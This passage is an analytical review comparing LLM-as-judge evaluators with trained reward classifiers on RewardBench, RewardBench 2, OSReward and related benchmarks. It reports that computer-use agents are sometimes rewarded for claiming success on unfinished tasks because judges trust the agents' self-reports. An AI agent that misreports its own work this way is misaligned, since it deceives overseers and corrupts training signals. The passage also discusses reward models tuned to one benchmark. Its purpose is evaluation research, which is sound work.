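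The lead is small, though, and the labels may explain it. GPT-4o was scored largely on its agreement with GPT-4-turbo, its predecessor from the same company, and when three people checked a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4's labels matched theirs only 75% to 78% of the time. The ranking also varied with the task. On helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 83.8% on pairs, but Eurus-RM-7b, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, reached 81.8%. On harmful requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the best answer in only 30% of the lists. Zhou and colleagues note that safety policies sometimes make judges give neutral verdicts on such material. Classifiers avoid this problem because they don't write anything. Judges also lost more accuracy than classifiers when the test moved from pairs to lists.

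### RewardBench 2 in 2025

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues published in June 2025, showed that judges had caught up with the best classifiers in its comparison. The table shows best-of-4 accuracy for every domain except Ties, which has its own scoring method. The average gives each domain equal weight.

| Evaluator | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
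|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview, April 2025 (judge) | 55.3 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 77.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (classifier) | 37.2 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (judge) | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (judge) | 54.4 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 (judge) | 39.7 | 65.2 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 |
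| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, May 2025 (judge) | 46.9 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM 8B (classifier) | 41.9 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (judge) | 33.1 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 64.9 |

Gemini's half-point lead over QRM-Gemma means very little. Its 12-point lead over GPT-4o, released only eight months earlier, is more impressive. GPT-4o scored below ArmoRM, the classifier that led the first RewardBench, so on this test judges went from trailing that classifier in 2024 to being well ahead of it in 2025. But other classifiers were improving too, and Skywork-Reward-V2 soon passed Gemini by seven points.

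Gemini and QRM-Gemma have nearly equal averages because each is much better than the other at some tasks. Gemini's two big wins are on tasks where an answer has to be checked step by step, which is where frontier judges should lead if the case for them is right.

The precise instruction domain has 160 prompts, each a real user's request with an added condition, such as answering without the letter "u" or putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. Programs confirmed that one answer meets the condition and three don't. All four answers come from the same model, so their general quality is similar, and a classifier that has learned to recognise good writing can't use that skill to pick the right one. A judge can check an answer sentence by sentence. QRM-Gemma scored 37.2, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

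Another classifier, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored higher than QRM-Gemma on this domain, at 45.0. The only judges to beat it were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 scored the same as ArmoRM, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored lower. So being a strong general model wasn't enough. The judge presumably also has to check the answers, and many seem to have read them more casually.

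Judges have a broader advantage in maths. The 183 questions range from middle-school geometry to college-level calculus and combinatorics, and people verified every item. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1 and the two best Claude models about 75, while QRM-Gemma scored 69.9 and the best classifier that Malik and colleagues trained for their own experiments scored 71.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro is generally more capable than Flash but scored 28 points lower, a gap that weaker maths can't plausibly explain. The cause may be how the model responded to the judging prompt, in which case a judge's score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

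QRM-Gemma's lead in factuality reflects a weakness of Gemini 2.5 Flash more than a weakness of LLM judges in general. This domain pairs 475 questions from real users with wrong answers that contain subtle errors, such as an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six in cricket. Some of the errors arose naturally, while others came from models that the team had told to insert mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 65.7, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored almost 83, slightly above the best classifier's 81.3. A judge needs to know the facts to recognise a false claim, and Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, may know fewer of them. Two language models supplied the labels for this domain, so the judges' high scores may partly reflect agreement among similar models.

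On safety, however, ten of the 17 leading classifiers beat every judge. Each of the 450 safety prompts comes with one answer that correctly declines and three that comply. In one, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts the refusal as correct, though a sensible person could disagree. As with refusals in the first RewardBench, the right answer is partly a convention, which a classifier can learn from its training data. QRM-Gemma scored 95.8 and one of the older Skywork classifiers 96.9, compared with 90.9 for the best judge. Some of the difference may be an artifact of the testing, since Malik and colleagues mention that commercial models' safety filters may have blocked some of these requests.

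The classifiers' lead in focus is harder to explain. To make the wrong answers for these 495 prompts, the team had a language model alter each request slightly, then collected answers to the altered version. For example, one user asks for the arguments for and against dropping the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong answer discusses the bomb's long-term effects on the environment. Spotting this requires no expertise, yet Gemini scored 86.7 and GPT-4.1 only 73.4, while the 8-billion-parameter URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 97.6. Judges may give an accurate, well-written answer too much credit even when it answers a different question. Preference training may correct this, because people rarely choose an answer to something they didn't ask. Training experiments by Malik and colleagues suggest that the choice of preference data strongly affects scores in this domain.

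The best judges of early 2025 were ahead of trained reward models in maths and precise instructions, about level in factuality, and behind in safety and focus. Gemini's overall lead depends on giving every domain equal weight, because the two domains it won clearly are small. If every question outside Ties counted equally, QRM-Gemma would lead with about 83% to Gemini's 79%.

All of these judges are now more than a year old. If the case for frontier judges is right, the models of 2026 should score much higher, at least in maths and precise instructions, but there seems to be no published score on the full RewardBench 2 for any frontier model released this year. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) runs judges on part of the benchmark. It leaves out Ties, because that section doesn't suit a judge that must pick a single best answer, and reserves 100 cases from each of the other domains for developing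 its method. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with the 2025 ranking. Leaving Ties out of the 2025 results would move Claude 3.7 Sonnet from behind QRM-Gemma to first place in the table above, with an average of 77.0.

### Tests with images and computer use

Newer benchmarks often test frontier judges on tasks for which few trained classifiers exist. A high score on these tasks shows that a judge is useful, but it can show that judges have overtaken classifiers only if the benchmark also tests classifiers on the same tasks.

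Early results for images were mixed, and at the start of 2025 a small classifier could still compete with frontier judges. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labeled pairs of answers to prompts that include images. The best of the vision-language models tested as judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the better answer 72% of the time, though that figure involves no comparison with a classifier. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) includes such a comparison, on a similar test called VL-RewardBench. Its 7-billion-parameter classifier, which reads images as well as text, had the highest average across categories of any model tested, open or closed, at 70.0%. Its overall accuracy, which gives larger categories more weight, was 65.8%, the best only among open models.

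On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the successor to the first of these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 66% and 75%, compared with more than 90% for people. Even strong judges therefore make many mistakes that people don't, but a comparison with people doesn't show whether judges score better than classifiers.

The most recent evidence comes from agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. A judge has to decide whether the agent completed its task from a record that can run to a hundred steps. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well judges do this. The team set up realistic web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android environments, wrote about 800 tasks for them, and had agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempt the tasks. Three people read the full record of each attempt and independently labelled it a success or failure,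 and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The finished set has 1,019 attempts, of which 43% succeeded.

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as prompted judges. Each judge saw the agent's last five screenshots and its written thoughts and actions from every step. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 just behind. GPT-4o scored 81.0%, and a judge that called every attempt a failure would have scored 57%. Sun and colleagues call about 90% a common working threshold for a reward model used in training, which seems to be a rule of thumb.

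Progress is clearer on OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 attempts, mostly ones where the human labellers disagreed. GPT-4o scored 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. This 30-point gain is good evidence that better general models make better judges. A judge that rejected every attempt would score about the same as Opus, because 70% of the attempts failed, but it would miss every success, whereas Opus recognised about 70% of both the successes and the failures.

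Two-thirds of the judges' mistakes on the benchmark were accepting an incomplete task as finished, and this was the most common error for every judge. The judges appear to rely heavily on what the agent wrote about its own work. Removing the record of its thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge saw made less than half a point of difference. The judges can therefore pass an agent that fails but reports success. On the hard subset, GPT-4o caught 17% of the failures and Opus 4.8 caught 70%, so stronger models make this mistake much less often but still miss many failures. The error is damaging when training a policy because it rewards the agent for claiming to have finished when it hasn't.

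OSReward's results allow a comparison between frontier judges and two judges that Sun and colleagues trained from open Qwen3.5 models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. OSReward doesn't test any classifier reward models, so its results can't show that frontier judges have overtaken them on this task.

| Judge | All attempts | OSReward-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (prompted) | 89.7 | 69.7 |
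| GPT-5.5 (prompted) | 89.5 | 67.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B (trained) | 86.1 | 60.2 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B (trained) | 85.6 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (prompted, before training) | 82.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (prompted, before training) | 76.7 | 39.4 |

Training raised the smaller model's score by 9 points on the full set and 21 on the hard subset, but Opus 4.8 still led by nearly 4 points on the full set and more than 9 on the hard subset. The training data also came from frontier judges. Several strong models judged each of a separate set of attempts, and the team kept the attempts on which nearly all the judges agreed, along with one judge's written reasoning for the new model to imitate. OS-Shepherd's accuracy therefore comes partly from the frontier judges.

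The copy, OS-Shepherd-9B, is much cheaper, though. Judging the full benchmark once costs about $100 with Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B. A modest reinforcement learning run of 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost roughly $4,000 with Opus, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

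## Whether the reversal comes from the evaluators or from the tests

Both the judges and the tests changed between 2024 and 2025, so a judge that trails classifiers on RewardBench and leads them on a newer benchmark may have improved, or the newer benchmark may suit judges better. Comparing an older judge with an older classifier on both old and new tests is one way to separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues at Skywork published scores that allow this comparison. The classifier in the table is INF-ORM, which had the highest average score of the open classifiers they compared with their own.

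| Test | INF-ORM 70B (classifier) | GPT-4o (prompted judge) | Classifier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 86.7 | +8.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 64.9 | +11.6 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 59.8 | +10.4 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 73.1 | +2.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.4 | 67.1 | −2.7 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 73.8 | −3.3 |
| PPE Preference | 64.2 | 67.7 | −3.5 |

GPT-4o trails the same reward model by 11.6 points on RewardBench 2 but leads it by 3.5 points on PPE Preference. GPT-4o was already ahead on three of the six newer tests, so a judge could lead on those tests even if judges had not improved. Its lead on RMB is doubtful because GPT-4-turbo supplied the labels. The other two leads are measured against human votes on PPE Preference and questions with definite answers on PPE Correctness. JudgeBench's scoring rule favours reward models, because it penalises a judge for changing its verdict when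 the answers swap places.

INF-ORM led GPT-4o by more on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, so the change of test did not help GPT-4o. Judges caught up on RewardBench 2 because of better new models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on the same questions. On RMB and PPE, however, the choice of test explains a good part of the judges' success. Any estimate of how much judges gained on classifiers on RewardBench 2 depends on how reliable that benchmark's scores are.

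### What a half-point lead is worth

Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 77.2 on RewardBench 2, and the classifier QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 76.7. The margins of error below are calculated from the published scores and domain sizes and do not come from Malik and colleagues. If an evaluator gets a share p of n prompts right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Gemini's 55.3% on 160 precise instruction prompts, this is √(0.553 × 0.447 / 160), or 3.9 points.

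The benchmark's headline score is the plain average of six domain scores, so its standard error is one-sixth of the square root of the sum of the domains' squared standard errors. Gemini's squared errors add up to about 46, which gives a standard error of √46 / 6, or about 1.1 points. QRM-Gemma's is also 1.1. The standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.1²), about 1.6 points, so Gemini's lead is roughly a third of one standard error. This calculation treats the Ties score as a simple proportion, which is not quite accurate because the score also depends on the gaps between an evaluator's ratings.

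| Domain | Prompts | Gemini's lead over QRM-Gemma | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 160 | +18.1 | 5.5 |
| Maths | 183 | +11.2 | 4.5 |
| Ties | 102 | +0.2 | 5.2 |
| Safety | 450 | −4.9 | 1.7 |
| Focus | 495 | −8.7 | 1.8 |
| Factuality | 475 | −12.8 | 2.9 |
| Average, domains equal | 1,865 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Average, prompts equal | 1,865 | −4.1 | 1.2 |

Both evaluators answered the same prompts and probably failed on some of the same ones, which would make the true error of the difference smaller. But their results would have to correlate at about 0.9 for the half-point difference to equal even one standard error, and two evaluators with such different strengths can't correlate that closely. Item-level results for 188 evaluators on the benchmark of Malik and colleagues are public, so a paired test is possible for any two of those evaluators. Such a test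 is unlikely to show that the half-point difference is a real lead. Except in Ties, however, the gaps within domains range from 2.5 to nearly 5 standard errors, so the two evaluators really are good at different things.

The last row of the table gives every prompt the same weight. Under the official scoring, one precise instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one focus prompt because its domain has fewer prompts. Gemini's 65.7% on 475 factuality prompts equals 312.1 correct answers, and adding the other domains in the same way gives 1,472.3 out of 1,865, or 78.9%. QRM-Gemma gets 1,548.5, or 83.0%, a lead of more than three standard errors.

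Neither weighting has a strong justification. Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts and kept those that passed their checks, so a domain's size is a poor measure of its importance. For a developer training a maths tutor, the maths column is the relevant one. The ranking can't support a general claim that one of these two evaluators is better.

A later version of the RewardBench 2 results, which includes newer entrants, is less favourable to judges. Skywork's second-generation classifier leads at 84.1, and the best frontier judge, the release version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 79.5, a gap of about three standard errors. LMUnit, a trained judge that Contextual AI built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores 82.1. The Skywork classifier even scores higher than Gemini on precise instructions, 66.3 to 61.9, though that gap is within the margin of error. Gemini keeps a clear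 lead only in maths, at 89.8 to 77.6. Among the evaluators in that version, judges had closed most of the gap but had not reversed it.

### Where the right answers came from

A benchmark can unintentionally favour LLM judges if language models decided which answers count as right. RewardBench 2 is a mixed case, because Malik and colleagues collected answers from 20 models and used a different method to label them in each domain. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the team checked them for overlap with 20 common evaluations.

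Programs checked whether answers met a precise instruction. In maths, the team sampled five solutions from each of several strong models and took the most common result as the provisional answer. A small Llama model then matched solutions against it, and the team checked every item by hand. For safety, GPT-4o applied written rubrics and people reviewed its decisions. In the focus domain, any answer to an altered request automatically counts as wrong, so the team verified the method instead of each item. Factuality relied most on language models.

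Labels from language models are a poor explanation for the judges' strongest results. If such labels favoured judges, Gemini would compare best with QRM-Gemma in factuality and worst where programs or people decided the final labels. Instead, it compares worst in factuality, and its two clear wins are in precise instructions and maths, which have the most reliable labels in the benchmark.

The factuality results deserve more suspicion because language models produced the labels. GPT-4o first sorted each answer as accurate or inaccurate. The team grouped these answers into sets of four, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each set, and discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. The remaining labels therefore reflect judgments shared by an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, later models from the same two companies,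 scored about 17 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in this domain. Models from the same company may share errors as well as correct judgments, and Gemini would be marked wrong whenever it was right and both labelling models were wrong.

The scores suggest that, but they can't establish it. Flash may just know less, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5. The labellers themselves also did badly when the team tested them as judges, so being related to a labeller apparently helps less than one might expect. GPT-4o scored 56.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.3, although Claude had picked the official answer in every set the team kept. When asked a slightly different question about the same four answers, Claude disagreed with its own earlier choice more than a quarter of the time.

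Classifiers may also have learned GPT-4o's preferences from their training data. Malik and colleagues trained classifiers on two preference datasets: 80,000 pairs from Skywork, and the Tulu mix, which has 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had chosen the better answer. On all five of the 7- or 8-billion-parameter backbones for which they compared the two datasets, the Tulu mix gave a higher factuality score, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. This could be because part of the factuality domain measures agreement with GPT-4o, or because a dataset more than three times as large taught the classifiers more about accuracy. Having people relabel a few hundred of the factuality sets would probably show which explanation is right.

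### Self-preference

Judges may also favour answers from their own model or related models. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them.

The usual solution is to have different evaluators score the same answers. Malik and colleagues did this for classifiers, apparently for the first time. They had eight models answer 977 prompts and compared how different classifiers ranked the answers. Classifiers built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked their own family's answers higher than classifiers built on the other two families did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the classifiers by training data. Classifiers can therefore show self-preference as judges do, and some of it seems to come from the backbone model.

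*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to prompted judges from four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, so the experiment measures how much judges favour other models in their own family.

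A naive measure of a judge's bias toward its own model family compares how often it supports that family's answers with how often it supports the others'. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and the naive measure had a 0.95 correlation with answer quality. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support a family's answers got from its own judges with the support they got from other judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the others. Yi's got 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from the others, so Yi's bias was as large as Qwen's, at 7.6 points. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

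Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token, and adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the effect by 61%. Adding human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce it. But the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items, so their verdicts could have missed small differences in quality.

Other work finds much less self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposed subtracting a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives itself, so that high scores for good answers don't count as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that judges' errors need a baseline too. When a judge prefers its own wrong answer, the question is usually one it finds hard, and it might have accepted anyone's wrong answer. Self-preference should therefore be measured as how much more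 readily the judge accepts its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong one from another model of about the same ability. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated selections made by various models, including themselves. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good from bad, the analysis found no positive self-preference on average, though individual judges varied a good deal.

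The disagreement may depend on which judges the researchers tested. Awuni and colleagues used open models from 2024 that were unreliable in other ways too, but newer models may still have the problem. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade spreadsheets that AI agents had built for tasks such as valuing a company. They left Sonnet's own work out of one analysis, citing "significant self-evaluation bias". Sonnet also gave the agents' work higher marks than human experts did, even with a detailed rubric, though it may simply be lenient toward work that looks finished.

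On RewardBench 2, self-preference can affect accuracy only when a set mixes answers from different model families. In the precise instructions domain, all four answers in a set come from one model, so self-preference cannot explain Gemini's lead over QRM-Gemma, which is widest there. No Google model is listed as a source of answers for the five domains outside Ties, so neither Gemini nor QRM-Gemma could favour answers from its own family in those domains. Self-preference is harder to rule out for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both contributed answers to the factuality domain. If those two wrote more than their share of the accurate answers, a mild family preference would raise the newer models' scores.

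### How the judges took the test

Malik and colleagues tested each judge with two prompts and reported the better result. If both prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, taking the higher score would add about 0.56 standard errors on average, or 0.6 points here, which is slightly more than Gemini's lead over QRM-Gemma. The actual gain must be smaller because both prompts used the same questions, and it disappears when one prompt is clearly better. Classifiers also benefit from selection, since Malik and colleagues trained about 120 of them and listed the best for each combination of backbone and data.

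The prompt that shows all four answers together gives a judge information that a classifier never has. Exactly one answer in each maths set is correct, so any result that appears twice must be wrong, and a judge could use this to rule out answers without solving the problem. There is no evidence that judges do so. Still, picking the best of four answers is a different task from scoring each one without seeing the others, and the second is closer to how most training methods use a reward model.

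The other prompt, which asks for a separate rating of each answer, removes that advantage but produces ties. In the item-level data, evaluators received partial credit for a tie in about 2% of cases, too few to matter across the whole set. Ties may be concentrated among the judges that used ratings, though. The partial credit equals what a judge would score on average by breaking ties at random.

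Order effects are larger. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, and for Gemma 78.8% did. Random indecision can't explain rates this high, because if a judge picks a given answer with probability p whatever the order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. A rate above 50% therefore means that position affects the choice, and these judges did pick the first answer 78% of the time.

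Position bias can't have produced the judges' gains, however, because it lowers their scores. Suppose a judge would otherwise be right 85% of the time, but in one case out of ten it picks whichever answer comes first. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, the judge scores 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 25, or 79%. The bias would raise a score only if the right answers tended to be in the position the judge favours.

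The scores of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ much more. The preview of May 2025 scored 67.7 on RewardBench 2 and 53.4 in maths, while the release version scored 79.5 and 89.8. Flash's score changed by only half a point from preview to release. It seems unlikely that Google improved Pro's mathematical judgment by 36 points in one step, so something probably went wrong in how the preview handled the test. A single published score for a prompted judge can evidently be off by far more than its standard error. Classifiers are less prone to this problem because they don't have to follow instructions or produce a verdict that a program must extract.

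### The fall of the first RewardBench's leaders

Classifiers that had topped the first RewardBench typically scored around 20 points lower on the second, and Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned their models to the first. This can happen without cheating, because a team that trains dozens of variants and keeps the one with the best benchmark score will end up with a model that suits that benchmark. If enough teams did this, both the classifiers' lead in 2024 and the later reversal were smaller than they appeared.

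But the second benchmark was also meant to be harder. Lambert told VentureBeat that the new version has more challenging prompts and scoring. Guessing is also less likely to produce a correct answer, which would lower scores by itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which nobody is likely to have tuned to RewardBench, lost 22 and 20 points, so at first sight tuning does not explain the drop.

That comparison unfairly favors the classifiers, because a high score should fall less than a low one when the number of answers rises from two to four. If an evaluator ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones with probability p³. The third column of the table below shows this formula applied to the scores Liu and colleagues list for the two benchmarks. It is a rough calculation, not a published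 result.

| Evaluator | RewardBench | Expected from the format alone | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B (classifier) | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (classifier) | 95.0 | 85.7 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B v0.2 (classifier) | 94.3 | 83.9 | 75.3 |
| ArmoRM 8B (classifier) | 90.4 | 73.9 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o (prompted judge) | 86.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (prompted judge) | 84.2 | 59.7 | 64.7 |

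For INF-ORM, the new format accounts for about half of the drop in score. All eight older open classifiers compared scored between 6 and 17 points below what the formula predicts from the change in format, while one judge matched its prediction and the other beat it. Because mistakes usually cluster on difficult questions, the formula's predictions are too low, and the classifiers' shortfall is probably larger than these figures. Something other than the format lowered the classifiers' scores more than the judges' scores.

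An obvious explanation is that the classifiers were tuned to the first RewardBench, and results from the two Gemma-based classifiers hint at this. The LDL model, which shares a backbone with Skywork's, beat it by 0.7 points on the first RewardBench but lost to it by 2.8 on the second. Liu and colleagues found more generally that progress from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably bring better results elsewhere. Alternatively, the new questions may test things that classifiers are bad at. GPT-4o did even worse than QRM-Gemma on precise instructions, however, so that category isn't a clear example of a weakness specific to classifiers. The evidence favours some tuning, but a comparison with only two judges can't show how much.

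LLM judges from 2024 still trailed trained reward models on the new benchmark, which removed whatever had inflated the old scores. INF-ORM's lead over GPT-4o grew, while ArmoRM's shrank from 3.7 points to 1.6. Tuning can explain why classifiers looked nearly perfect on the first RewardBench, but not why newer judges score so much higher than GPT-4o on the second.

### Old judges in new papers

Many comparisons understate current judges simply because they don't include any. In *RIGHTDIFF* (November 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues present a trained judge that they say outperforms "leading proprietary LLM judges". The proprietary judges in their main comparison are GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. Their 8-billion-parameter model averages 81.1 across RewardBench and RM-Bench, and GPT-4o averages 79.6. Because that version of GPT-4o was more than two years old,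 the 1.5-point lead is very little evidence of how the trained judge compares with current frontier models.

Papers introducing trained evaluators understandably reuse old baselines, because those already have published scores and running a frontier judge over thousands of pairs costs money. But this biases the literature toward trained evaluators, because each new one is compared with general models from two generations back and, at most, the latest trained evaluators.

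In this case the scalar reward models are out of date too. Chen and colleagues compare their judge against ArmoRM and others of its generation, and their claim to surpass all open reward models depends on that choice. Skywork's second-generation scalar reward model on the same Qwen3-8B backbone had been public since July 2025. Liu and colleagues report that it scored 93.7 on RewardBench and 82.6 on RM-Bench. Its average is 88, seven points above the new judge.

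## What a better foundation model, written reasoning and training each add

Compared with a classifier on the same leaderboard, a frontier judge usually has a stronger foundation model, can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and has not been trained specifically to judge. When o1-preview beat the best classifier on JudgeBench by 11 points, the cause could have been its foundation model, its reasoning or both. Experiments that vary one of these factors at a time separate the causes fairly well, though they mostly use open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer.

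### Classifiers gain from a better backbone too

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained classifiers from several backbones on the same 350,000 preference pairs and kept the best run for each backbone. A "base" backbone has only learned to continue text, while an "instruct" one has also been trained to follow requests.

| Backbone of the classifier | Factuality | Maths | Ties | Precise instructions | Focus | Safety | Average |
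|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 72.0 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 36.2 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 74.3 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 44.4 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 81.3 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 69.9 | 68.3 | 71.1 | 36.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 74.7 | 71.6 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 73.3 |

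Moving from the base to the instruct version adds 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, with the same number of parameters. About half of each gain comes from Ties, the section that tests the spacing of scores. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds only 3.3 points, roughly two standard errors. That gain comes from factuality, maths and Ties, while the scores for precise instructions, safety and focus fall a little. A larger backbone seems to give a classifier more knowledge, which doesn't help it check precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u".

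A model's strengths in particular domains also carry over to the classifier built on it. Qwen's instruct models are good at maths for their size, and the 7-billion-parameter classifier built on one beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama classifier at maths. Malik and colleagues also compared classifiers built on successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open chat model. The classifier built on the second stage scored higher than the one built on the first in maths (62.8 against 57.9) but lower in safety (86.0 against 89.8). They say these differences match the changes in the chat model itself.

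This makes the usual leaderboard comparison unfair to classifiers as a method, because it compares classifiers built on open backbones with judges built on frontier ones. Replacing an output layer requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't build a classifier on Claude or Gemini. Going by the table, a frontier backbone would help classifiers most with maths and factuality, and the best judges had their clearest lead in maths.

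A larger foundation model does not guarantee a better classifier, however. *R3* (2025), a paper on trained judges, lists scores on the first RewardBench of 92.0 for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron classifier, and 92.5 and 93.8 for first-generation Skywork classifiers with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. In Skywork's second generation, an 8-billion-parameter model easily beat older models with 70 billion. Among open classifiers, differences in data have often mattered more than differences in size.

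### Judges depend on the backbone more, but less predictably

Prompted judges improve far more with size than trained classifiers do. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists RewardBench scores of 65.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 84.0 for the 70-billion-parameter version, both used as judges. The gain is 18 points, though weak judges have more room to improve than classifiers that already score above 90. Preference training probably gives a small classifier much of the ability that a small prompted judge lacks.

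On difficult questions, the benefit of a larger foundation model may depend on whether the judge can reason first. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) lists JudgeBench scores of 40.9, 52.3 and 56.9 for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In Nandakishore's test, which required one-line verdicts, moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B added 9 points on the easier RewardBench but only 0.4 on JudgeBench. The two tests used different models and scoring rules, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it makes sense that a model with more mathematical ability can't use much of it when it has to answer at once.

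Stronger or newer models don't always make better judges, even within one family. In the first RewardBench 2 results, the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7, below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.2. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71.2, below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 75.4. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1 mini overall, 72.3 to 65.7, but scored lower in maths, 65.2 to 72.1.

Refusals and safety filters explain very little of this. The safety scores of the two Gemini models differ by 2.8 points and those of the two Claude models by 1.2, and safety counts for only a sixth of the average.

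The prompt is a better explanation for Claude's results. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on precise instructions and 16.1 points lower on focus, but 12.2 points higher on Ties. Each judge was tested with two prompts, one that shows all four answers together and one that has the judge rate them separately, and its published score comes from whichever worked better. If 3.7 Sonnet did better with the first prompt and Sonnet 4 with the second, the differences between their scores reflect the prompts as well as the models. Seeing the answers side by side should make it easier to find the one that obeys an instruction or stays on topic. The published ranking doesn't show which prompt produced which score, so this explanation is a guess.

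Gemini's biggest gap was in maths, and it disappeared with the release version of Pro. A limit on output length could explain the preview's low score, because maths problems need the longest reasoning and a judge that runs out of tokens gives no verdict.

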